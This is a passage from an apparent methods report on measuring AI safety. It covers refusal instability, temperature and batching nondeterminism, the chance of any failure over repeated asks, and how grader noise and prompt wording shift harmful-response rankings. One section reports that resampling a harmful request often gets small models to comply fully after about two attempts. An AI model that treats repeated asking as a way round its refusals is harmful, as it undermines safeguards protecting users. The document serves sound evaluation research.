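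All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers. The variance could easily split differently for harmful requests, particularly if a model refuses most of them every time, so a pilot should measure its own split. Wang also warns against the common shortcut of rerunning the whole benchmark a few times and reporting the standard deviation of the scores. That figure leaves out the error from the draw of prompts and is a poor estimate of the remaining noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, its variance was about 500 times that of an estimate based on question-by-question results.

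### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025; revised October 2026) has the most detailed measurements of repeated refusals. Larsen tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, without any jailbreak. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

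Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts had at least one change of label among their 20 answers. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
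| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Temperature affects some models more than others. Llama is nearly the most stable at temperature 0 and the least stable at 1.0, while Qwen 3 hardly changes above 0.3.

These percentages depend on how many answers Larsen collected. If a prompt gets an unusual label 5 per cent of the time, five answers will show a change 23 per cent of the time and 20 answers 64 per cent of the time. Some of the instability comes from the middle label, partial compliance. Counting it as harmful lowers the share of prompts that change over 20 answers from 24.9 to 17.8 per cent on average, and counting it as safe lowers the share to 11.4 per cent. The kind of request matters even more. In Larsen's grouping by keyword, the most common label covered less than 80 per cent of the answers for 89 per cent of the copyright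 prompts, but for none of the 15 self-harm prompts. A pilot without copyright prompts may therefore need fewer answers per prompt than the averages suggest.

Larsen also estimated how many answers per prompt an evaluator needs. He did this only for Llama, with a larger Llama model as grader. He checked how often a single answer had the same label as the majority of the five answers at that temperature. They agreed 98.7 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 per cent at 1.0. With three answers, agreement was 99.7 and 94.8 per cent. He therefore recommends one answer at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when pooling temperatures.

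The agreement figures are too high because the majority of five includes the answers being compared with it. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half of the time. Either a single answer or the majority of three would match the majority of five fresh answers 50 per cent of the time. When the five include the answers being compared, a single answer matches their majority 69 per cent of the time, and the majority of three matches it 81 per cent of the time. All five match it by definition. The bias is smaller for prompts with a clear majority, but this advice concerns the unstable ones.

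Larsen's measure also concerns each prompt's label, while a ranking uses the average over all prompts. If a model answers a prompt harmfully 10 per cent of the time, one answer in ten will disagree with the majority label, and Larsen counts that as an error. The harmful-response rate should include these answers, because they bring the prompt's average to 10 per cent. A majority vote over many answers would almost always record the prompt as safe. A team that collects replicates for a ranking should therefore average them rather than take a vote, although Larsen suggests voting for high-stakes decisions. In the invented pilot, three answers per prompt reduce B's standard error by only half a point, even if they make the individual labels more reliable.

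Finally, the grader caused at least nine of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 by giving different labels to identical answers.

### Why temperature 0 does not repeat exactly

At temperature 0 the model does not sample at random, so identical runs should give identical text. In Larsen's data, Llama gave the same text under all five seeds for 73 per cent of prompts, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18 per cent.

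The cause is rounding. A model computes the score of each possible next token by adding up many numbers, rounding as it goes, so the order of addition can change the result. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, the numbers this format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1.

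The order of addition often depends on other people's requests. Servers save time by processing several requests together in a batch, and the low-level software groups the additions differently when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the calculations can be repeatable for a given batch size and still vary for the user, who doesn't control the batch.

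Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64 per cent. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two answers can differ more and more. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of refusals with temperature-0 runs, found that only 12 to 58 per cent of answers were identical between runs, but verdicts changed in just 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of cases. The changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. At these rates, between one and three of a model's 60 verdicts would change, which still matters when neighbouring models are three harmful answers apart.

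Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested the effect of batching alone by running three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 on the same prompts with different batch sizes. An automatic scorer found changed verdicts on 0.51 per cent of the safety prompts. When he read 63 candidate cases, only 17 showed a real change in behaviour, which lowers the rate to about 0.16 per cent. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent. He then reran 55 suspect cases with software that fixes the order of addition whatever the batch size. Changing the batch size changed 22 verdicts with the ordinary software and none with the fixed-order software. Only one person did the manual check, but the rerun is convincing evidence that the order of addition caused the changes in his set-up.

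The effect can be much larger for reasoning models, because the long chain of thought they write before answering contains many more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On AIME 2024, a small set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups. Two ordinary models of about the same size varied by less than 2 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same reasoning model varied by only 1 point, so the small size of AIME accounts for much of the 9 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on AIME disappeared for all four models. The paper reports no equivalent figures for refusals, and an answer to a mathematics problem has many more places to go wrong than a one-line refusal.

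### Models whose temperature cannot be set

Teams that test commercial models over the internet can't choose the batch size or number format, and often can't choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, including Opus 5, return an error if a request sets a non-default temperature. The guide adds that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on earlier models.

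OpenAI's reasoning models seem to have similar restrictions. In *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's developer forum, a user's table lists them as generally not accepting sampling settings, except for GPT-5.2 when reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's *model guidance* states that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none". If sampling settings still require it, nobody outside the company can run these two models at temperature 0.

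Refusals also vary in commercial models. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked several models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in another, under settings that were supposed to be deterministic. A single run would most likely have recorded no refusal. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website and in none through the API, so a result that is stable across runs can still depend on how the model is accessed. The study used a single borderline statement and models that are no longer the newest, so it can't show how large the within-prompt variance is for Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra on a typical set of harmful requests. A pilot that includes such models needs at least a few replicates per prompt to estimate that variance.

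A comparison with mixed temperature settings is also hard to interpret. If the pilot ran A to D at temperature 0 but E's temperature was fixed at its default, part of E's 35 per cent might come from the temperature. Running all five at their defaults avoids this problem if the claim is about the models as their developers supply them.

### What a lower temperature does to the score

Lowering the temperature can reduce noise, but it also changes the quantity being measured. If every prompt had a 10 per cent chance of getting a harmful answer at a higher temperature, a run at temperature 0 could produce none.

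If B's temperature-0 answer to a prompt is harmful exactly when more than half of its sampled answers would be, B fails at temperature 0 only on the 5 per cent of prompts where its sampled answers are always harmful. (Real models follow this rule only roughly, since the verdict depends on a long series of tokens.) B's score drops from 10 to 5 per cent, the same as A's in the pilot, and its standard error drops from 3.9 to 2.8 points. The estimate is more precise, but it misses half of the harmful answers that users would get.

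Miller advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. In one of his examples, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each becomes either 0 or 1. The within-prompt variance disappears, but the between-prompt variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per prompt, the total variance stays the same, and collecting more answers per prompt can no longer reduce it. In a second example, the probabilities run from one third to 1, and the average score also rises, from 67 to 75 per cent. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, agree with the first example. Prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total was similar.

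Changing the temperature can raise or lower the score. In Larsen's study, full compliance was lowest, at 3.0 per cent, when the temperature was 1.0. He suggests that the answers may have become less coherent and so failed to engage with the request, which would make the model look safer without making it safer.

Fixed temperature-0 runs are still useful. Kadadekar needed them because, without random picks, any change in an answer must come from the serving conditions he was varying. They help a developer check whether an update has broken a particular refusal for the same reason. They also save compute, since a second answer to the same prompt adds little, and they suit products that run at temperature 0, the setting Larsen recommends for safety-critical uses. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling with several runs if the team has the resources, and 32-bit arithmetic if it relies on a single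 temperature-0 run. For a ranking meant to show users which model is safer, it is better to sample at the temperature they will get.

### The average rate and the chance of any failure

The average harmful-response rate describes what happens when each user asks once. Someone who wants a harmful answer can simply ask again, and for that person the relevant measure is the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts. For a prompt with probability x, it is:

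chance of any failure in k answers = 1 − (1 − x)^k

A model's score is the average of this quantity over the prompts. It's the safety counterpart of pass@k, which Yuan and colleagues describe as the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

The order of two models can depend on the measure the team uses. Suppose C always fails on 15 per cent of the prompts and never fails on the others. The table compares C with two versions of B, the one described above and one with a 10 per cent chance of failing on each prompt.

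| Model | Temperature 0 | Average rate | Any failure in 3 | Any failure in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, failures mostly on certain prompts | 5% | 10% | 15% | 17% |
| B, equal chance on every prompt | 0% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| C, same prompts every time | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of B are safer than C for people who ask once. The first version is worse than C from the fourth attempt on, and the second version is already worse at the second attempt, at 19 per cent. With one answer per prompt, the two versions of B would look the same, so the pilot can't show whether B or C is safer against a persistent user.

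The average rate alone is also not enough to estimate the chance of at least one failure in k attempts. Putting B's 10 per cent into the formula gives 65 per cent for ten attempts, which is correct only if all prompts are equally risky. The team has to collect at least k answers to each prompt. If it has K answers and c of them are harmful, the best estimate for that prompt is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one harmful answer. For example, if two answers out of ten are harmful, 64 of the 120 possible groups of three contain at least one of them, which gives 53 per cent.

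Larsen's data suggest that repeating a prompt often gets a small model to comply. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, at least one of 20 answers complied fully. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. This median leaves out prompts on which a model complies too rarely for 20 answers to show it, so it describes the prompts that models refuse least reliably, not the typical prompt. It also mixes four temperatures.

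Counting a prompt as failed if any of its answers fails also makes the score much more sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If a grader wrongly marks 2 per cent of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, a perfectly safe model gets an average failure rate of 2 per cent but appears to fail at least once in ten answers on 18 per cent of prompts. A team that reports this measure should therefore have a person read the answers marked as harmful.

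## The same grader asked twice

A grader that marks a harmless answer as harmful may mark it as harmless a minute later. A team can measure how often this happens by sending the tested models' same answers to the same grader again, with the same instructions and settings. Any difference between the two sets of verdicts comes from the grader.

### Measuring how often verdicts change

Researchers use "flip rate" for several different quantities, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its definition. If a grader marks an answer harmless 95 per cent of the time and harmful otherwise, the flip rate could be reported as 5 per cent (how often the less common verdict appears), 9.5 per cent (how often two gradings disagree, 2 × 0.05 × 0.95) or 14 per cent (how often three gradings are not all the same).

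Cohen's kappa can be used to compare two runs of one grader, just as it is for two graders. Suppose regrading C's 60 answers changes two of the nine harmful verdicts to harmless and two harmless verdicts to harmful. The runs agree on 56 answers, or 93 per cent, and kappa is 0.74. C's rate stays at 15 per cent because the changes cancel out. A team should therefore report both how many verdicts changed and how far the rate moved.

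Counting the changes in each direction separately also helps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for a grader that checked answers against lists of criteria. The grader gave three verdicts per criterion, and any two agreed about 95 per cent of the time.

### What random flips do to a rate

Suppose the grader reverses 5 per cent of correct verdicts at random, whatever the answer. B's true rate is 10 per cent. The grader catches 95 per cent of the harmful answers, which adds 9.5 points to the reported rate, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, which adds another 4.5. B's reported rate is 14 per cent. With a flip probability of f, the general formula is:

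reported rate = f + (1 − 2f) × true rate

C's 15 per cent becomes 18.5 per cent. Both rates move towards 50 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 4.5. Low rates move the most, because most of the answers are harmless and the grader has more chances to flag one wrongly. E's rate rises only from 35 to 36.5 per cent, while almost a third of the B answers marked harmful are actually harmless.

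Random flips also add noise. If the team grades the same 60 answers repeatedly, the harmful rate varies with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 60), or 2.8 points. Suppose B and C really gave six and nine harmful answers. In a single grading, B would get more harmful verdicts than C about 9 per cent of the time, and the two would tie another 9 per cent of the time. Averaging over regrades reduces this noise, but the averages settle at 14 and 18.5 per cent, a gap of 4.5 points when the true gap is 5.

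Real flips are rarely symmetric. If the grader misses 9 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the errors cancel out for B, whose rate stays at 10 per cent. C's rate falls to 14.5 per cent, so the gap is again 4.5 points. A correct rate for one model therefore doesn't show that the gaps between models are correct.

### How verdicts can flip while averages hold

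Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 to compare two models' answers to 500 general chat prompts. When Yorke repeated the comparison with nothing changed, the outcome (win, tie or loss) was different on 21.2 per cent of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point.

Random changes would produce about that result. If each of the 106 changed outcomes added or subtracted half a win at random, the overall score would typically shift by √106 × 0.5 / 500, or about one percentage point. With the same share of changes on 60 prompts, the typical shift would be about three points. Averages in large studies are stable partly because of the studies' size, so we can't expect the same stability from a small pilot.

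Overall results can hold even when a different model does the regrading. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) paired original answers to HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with marking checklists, with copies that contained a planted medical error. They later regraded a set of these pairs with two other models. The graders differed visibly, especially on general criteria, but under each of them the most common outcome was a tie between the original and the copy. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the same open model regraded 9,045 samples five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86 and 90 per cent of the samples got the same score every time, and the tested models' averages varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

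Whether such variation matters depends on the gaps between the models' scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector tasks, had GPT-4o Mini grade 200 items per task ten times each. The confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is small compared with the full range of model scores, but similar to the usual difference between neighbours in the ranking.

Most flips also come from a small number of close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports ten gradings of two sets of chat comparisons. The grader's verdict changed at least once on 12.5 to 13.5 per cent of the comparisons, and on those, about two in five pairs of runs disagreed. Across all the comparisons, two runs disagreed on about 5 per cent.

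Higher flip rates often come from tests made up mainly of close calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models choose between two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 per cent of verdicts differed from the grader's most common verdict on the same question. The median was 4 per cent for one grader and 6 per cent for the other, but the worst question reached 56 per cent, which was possible because graders could also declare a tie. Yagubyan had chosen pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. He also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and both graders often favoured an answer because of its position, so some of the flips come from the change in order.

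He concludes that a benchmark of 100 questions would have about 14 incorrect outcomes per run, enough to reverse the ranking of two models up to ten points apart with "non-trivial probability". A reversal is probably much less likely than one would expect from 14 errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

The contrast between verdicts and scores is even sharper in *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026). On two benchmarks for programming agents, as many as one in six verdicts changed when the team repeated a run, but the repeats contributed almost nothing to the variation in scores. The tasks accounted for 65 to 73 per cent of that variation and the choice of grader for 11 to 24 per cent. This may be partly because a pass mark turns each score into a verdict. With a pass mark of 75, a change from 74 to 76 flips the verdict but hardly affects the score. The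 agents also ran each task three times, and it is unclear whether the paper's "identical runs" include these new attempts, so the grader alone may be more stable than one flip in six suggests. When GPT-5.5 graded the work twice, the agreement was 0.81 on Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa.

In Yagubyan's study, by contrast, differences between repeated gradings of the same answer accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in scores. Nearly all the answers in the study were good, so differences in quality added little to the variation, and the grader's inconsistency made up a larger share of it. That share therefore depends as much on the answers being graded as on the grader.

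The most pessimistic figures come from *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026), a preregistered audit, meaning that the researchers set its pass marks in advance. They showed a grader partial solutions to arithmetic problems and used its estimated probability of a correct result to rank four solutions per problem. They required repeated rankings to have a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 no relation), but got 0.40. The probabilities changed by a median of only 0.007. The rankings were unstable because the four solutions usually had no meaningful order. On 84 per cent of the problems, they were all right or all wrong, and the closest two typically differed by less than a billionth in estimated probability.

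In another test, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests to a commercial service, each asking for a ranking of ten solutions, and sent byte-identical copies a day later. Only 78 of the rankings were exactly the same, short of the required 99, although 98.6 per cent of the individual pairs kept their order. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swap is enough to make two rankings differ.

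These results show that a little noise can reorder near-tied solutions to one problem. Neighbouring models in a safety pilot are often nearly tied too, so noise could also reorder them, but these results don't show that rankings of whole models are this unstable.

None of these studies regraded harmful-or-harmless verdicts on a set like the pilot's, so a team should measure its own flip rate. For the invented pilot, this takes only 300 more calls to the grader.

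### When perfect agreement means little

A regrade can also agree perfectly for the wrong reason. Many teams send their requests through a gateway, a service between their own software and the model provider. Some gateways store replies and return the stored copy when an identical request arrives. The two runs then match on every answer because the grader ran only once. Warning signs include regrades that arrive almost instantly or carry the same reply identifier as the original. At a temperature above 0, written reasons that match word for word on every answer are suspicious too. The team should switch off this cache before regrading. (Prompt caching, which many providers offer, isn't a problem here, because it saves only the work of processing the input and the model still writes a new reply.)

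A grader can also repeat its mistakes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026; not the Zhu of the audit) describes a small trial in which a grader scored 20 answers twice against eight-point checklists. No score changed, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000. Zhu points out that it would have been the same however good or bad the grader was.

Zhu's main study shows the kind of error such a coefficient can miss. He built 210 short science answers so that he knew which checklist points each one contained, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check them. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, it marked 10.4 per cent of the missing points as present and 0.1 per cent of the present points as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Zhu graded these answers only once, so he can't say how many of the errors would recur. But errors this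 one-sided and concentrated on a few lines are unlikely to be mostly random, so averaging repeated grades would probably leave most of them in place.

### Changes behind the same model name

Regrades a few minutes apart can't reveal a change that the provider makes next month. A general model name is often an alias that the provider can point to a newer version, so the same request may later reach a different grader. A dated version name is safer because it fixes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Behaviour can still change slightly as the surrounding software changes, according to Anthropic documentation that Zhu and Zhang cite.

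Waiting a day between rankings made almost no difference in the researchers' tests. Exact agreement between repeated rankings was 80.5 per cent within a day and 80.0 per cent across days, and five further days gave much the same result. This suggests that the random variation they first attributed to overnight changes was also present within a single day. Slower or sudden changes are still possible, because a few days of tests are weak evidence about the next six months.

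The technical details that providers return with each reply could not replace regrading. For a dated version of GPT-4.1, the field meant to identify the server's configuration took 19 different values in one day's tests, and replies with the same value agreed no more often than replies with different values. On DeepSeek's service the field never changed, but only 88 per cent of repeated rankings matched.

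Version changes matter most when a team grades its models at different times. If the team graded models A to D in March and E in September, a stricter grader in September would make E look more harmful. The team can fix this by keeping all the answers and grading all five models again in one session.

If that costs too much, the team can regrade a fixed set of old answers before each new round. Suppose 15 verdicts have changed. If about half changed in each direction, ordinary noise would explain them. If 12 changed from harmless to harmful and three changed the other way, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.035, which suggests that the grader has become stricter.

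Running an open model on the team's own computers removes the risk of an unannounced update, but some noise remains. Zhu and Zhang did this with software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. About 99 per cent of the well-formed rankings matched when the server was quiet, and 89 per cent when it was handling eight other streams of requests.

### The grader's own temperature

Published graders differ in their temperature settings. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a mental-health version of HealthBench, uses 0 to make verdicts reproducible and reports that HealthBench's own grading software defaults to 0.5. In Yagubyan's study, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for one grader, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for the other.

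Lowering a grader's temperature can make its verdicts more consistent but less accurate. Suppose the grader marks each of ten borderline answers harmful 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, or about four of the ten on average. If it always gives the more likely verdict at temperature 0, it marks none of them harmful. This removes the false alarms if the answers are harmless, but if they are harmful, the grader now misses all ten. A low temperature therefore suits a grader whose usual verdict is right. A team can set its grader to 0 for the main score and run a few regrades at a higher temperature to find close calls for a person to read.

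### Averaging or voting over regrades

A team with three verdicts per answer can average them or take the majority, and the two methods correct different problems. The table again uses the grader that reverses 5 per cent of correct verdicts at random. It shows how many prompts are needed to detect the difference between B and C in an unpaired comparison, with one answer per prompt, 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent significance level.

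| Grading | B's expected rate | C's expected rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grader errors | 10% | 15% | 683 |
| One verdict | 14% | 18.5% | 1,051 |
| Average of three verdicts | 14% | 18.5% | 806 |
| Majority of three verdicts | 10.6% | 15.5% | 729 |

Averaging three verdicts on the same answer reduces the noise but leaves the measured gap between models too small. Taking the majority verdict also restores most of the gap, because the majority is wrong only when at least two of the three verdicts are wrong, which happens 0.7 per cent of the time. Voting works here because the answer is fixed, so any variation between verdicts is the grader's error. A vote across replicates would instead discard information about how often the tested model gives a harmful answer.

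Voting works less well on close calls. If the grader marks a harmless answer harmful 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 verdicts is wrong 25 per cent of the time. If it marks the answer harmful 60 per cent of the time, more votes make the wrong result more likely. Yagubyan found that 11 votes matched the 50-vote majority 95 per cent of the time on average, but even 50 votes didn't reach that level for the less stable half of his questions. His standard was the grader's own majority, so these figures measure how quickly the verdict settles, not how often it is correct.

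Zhu and Zhang advise choosing the number of repeats and the voting rule in advance, and keeping every verdict. A team that regrades only until it gets the result it expects can change the ranking without noticing.

Even with an error-free grader, the unpaired comparison of B and C would need 683 prompts, so no number of regrades can make up for having only 60. Regrades also can't correct mistakes the grader makes every time. To find those, the team needs human verdicts on a sample of the answers, including some the grader marked harmless.

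## Changing the grader's instructions or the grader itself

Regrading shows how often a grader gives the same response a different verdict. Rewording the grading instructions or using another model as the grader would also change some verdicts. The effect on the ranking depends on whether those changes affect all tested models equally.

### Severity and interaction

Suppose a second grader marks the answers of B, C and D and is stricter than the first by the same amount for each model.

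| Tested model | First grader | Second grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 15% | +5 points |
| C | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| D | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

Both graders put the models in the same order, but the second is stricter. A grader's general strictness is called its severity. Severity matters when a team compares a model with a fixed limit, because C would pass a limit of 15 per cent under the first grader and fail it under the second. It does not affect the ranking when one grader marks all the models.

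Now suppose the second grader is just as strict on average, but stricter with some models than with others.

| Tested model | First grader | Second grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| C | 15% | 15% | 0 points |
| D | 20% | 25% | +5 points |

The average rise is again five points. B does five points worse than that average and C five points better, so C overtakes B. The disagreement that remains after subtracting the average shift is the model-by-grader interaction. It could arise if B often refuses and then adds general background on the topic, which the second grader counts as harmful, while C either refuses flatly or complies fully.

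Agreement statistics don't distinguish these two cases. If the second grader keeps all the first grader's harmful verdicts and adds new ones, the graders disagree on nine of the 180 answers in both tables. Agreement is then 95 per cent and kappa is 0.83 in both tables, although the ranking changes in only one.

An interaction between grader and model doesn't always change the order either. A strict grader can barely raise the rate of a model that flatly refuses almost everything, but it can greatly raise the rate of a model with many borderline answers. Often this only widens the gaps. The order changes when the model with many borderline answers started out slightly ahead.

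### Twelve wordings of the same instructions

Zhang tested 12 wordings of the grading instructions on his six models' answers to the 400 HarmBench prompts. All 12 share one definition of harm. Six tell the grader to split an answer into separate claims and check each one, and six ask for a single overall judgment. Within each group, three introduce the grader as an experienced safety expert and three only describe the task. This makes four types of instruction, each in three versions meant to differ only in phrasing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the six tested models, graded every answer under every wording at temperature 0.

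| Tested model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Swing over all 12 wordings | Largest swing from phrasing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 points | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 points | 14.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 points | 10.7 points |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
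| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

The 95 per cent interval for DeepSeek's swing runs from 20.4 to 28.7 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain it. The differences in wording look trivial. One version tells the grader to "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and another of the same type says to "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". DeepSeek's rate was 20.3 per cent with "Assess" and 37.5 per cent with "Determine". The third version was the strictest in all four types. Zhang suggests that its phrasing makes the grader stricter, but has no explanation of how.

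The deliberate differences between types had less effect. The average rate was 13.6 per cent with overall judgments and 10.7 per cent with claim-by-claim checks. Leaving out the expert introduction raised the average from 11.4 to 12.9 per cent.

Each swing is the difference between the strictest wording and the most lenient, so the swings would probably have been larger if Zhang had tried more wordings. The standard deviation across the 12 wordings is a less extreme measure, and for DeepSeek it works out at 8.8 points.

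Most of this movement came from some wordings being stricter than others overall. A two-way analysis of variance on the 72 published rates (six models under 12 wordings) attributes 71 per cent of their variation to the tested models, 18 per cent to the general strictness of each wording and 11 per cent to wordings affecting models differently (interaction). Part of that interaction does not affect the ranking, because it comes from DeepSeek's rate changing a lot and GPT-4.1's hardly at all, while DeepSeek stays far behind.

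The rankings therefore changed much less than the rates. Kendall's tau between two wordings averaged 0.89, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so on average less than one pair was reversed between two wordings. DeepSeek was the least safe model under every wording. Zhang describes MiniMax's place as the safest model as equally stable, and no wording put another model ahead of it on the full 400 prompts. But when he resampled the prompts 1,000 times, the order of MiniMax and GPT-4.1 depended on the wording in 51.5 per cent of the resamples.

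The least stable pair was GLM-5 and Sonnet, for which at least two wordings gave opposite orders in 83.6 per cent of the resamples. Kimi and Sonnet followed with 67.9 per cent. The chance that a single change of wording reverses GLM-5 and Sonnet is much lower. In the published rates, GLM-5 looks less safe under nine wordings, Sonnet looks less safe under two, and the models tie under one, so two wordings picked at random would give opposite orders 27 per cent of the time.

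The type of instruction affected the ranking of GLM-5 and Sonnet more than its phrasing did. When the grader checked each claim, GLM-5's rate averaged 14.9 per cent and Sonnet's 11.2 per cent, and GLM-5 looked less safe in all six versions. When it judged the response overall, both averaged about 17 per cent and the order varied. Phrasing had the larger effect, though, on how harmful the models looked in general.

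Copyright prompts caused much of the movement. Their harmful-response rate swung by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points for any other category. Since they make up a quarter of HarmBench, that alone would move the overall rate by about ten points, and the average over all six models moved by 12. (This comparison is rough, because Zhang's category rates imply an overall average of 9.4 per cent, while his model rates average 12.2.) Larsen's repeated answers were also least stable on copyright. The grader marked cybercrime answers harmful almost as often as copyright answers, at 15.0 and 17.5 per cent, yet the cybercrime rate swung by only 3.5 points. Zhang attributes the copyright swing to reasonable disagreement about whether paraphrasing a protected text does harm. Harassment had no swing, but only because the grader marked none of those answers harmful under any wording.

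Swings should therefore be much smaller in a pilot without copyright prompts, although Zhang doesn't report how the rankings would change without them. The study also lacks human verdicts, and it uses only one answer per prompt, so new answers might have reversed other pairs.

### Other models as graders

Zhang also split the same 12 wordings among three graders, four to each. The next table compares each grader's average harmful-response rate with the rate Sonnet produced on the same wordings in the main experiment.

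| Wordings | Grader | Average rate | Sonnet's average on the same wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim, versions 1 and 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall judgment, versions 1 and 2 | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| Version 3 of every type | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

GLM-5 seems to be a more lenient grader than Sonnet, although Zhang notes that it gave systematically higher rates than the other two graders. GLM-5 used only the third versions of the instructions, which were also the strictest under Sonnet, and Sonnet's average on those versions was almost three points higher. Zhang acknowledges that his design doesn't cleanly separate the grader from the wording.

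The three-grader run still gives some evidence about rankings. Average kappa between configurations fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Average tau fell from 0.89 to 0.74, which means that the number of reversed pairs out of 15 rose from less than one to about two. Because both runs used the same wordings, most of this drop must come from the graders. The largest swing in any model's rate rose only from 24.2 to 25.0 points. Adding graders therefore changed the order of the models more than it changed the range of their scores.

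### Rewriting a safety policy

Zhang relied on his own view that his wordings were equivalent, whereas Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had people check theirs in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They studied graders that read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then decide whether its behaviour was safe. An agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, often with tools. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions into a section at the front. Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points, such as the strength of the prohibitions and the list of exceptions. The researchers used a rewrite only if all three found no difference on any point.

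They also graded each record three times with the original policy. Subtracting the disagreement between those gradings leaves the share of changed verdicts that the rewrite caused. In a separate test, they replaced a strict policy with a deliberately lenient one.

| Grader | Changes when nothing was altered | Extra changes after an equivalent rewrite | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
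| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

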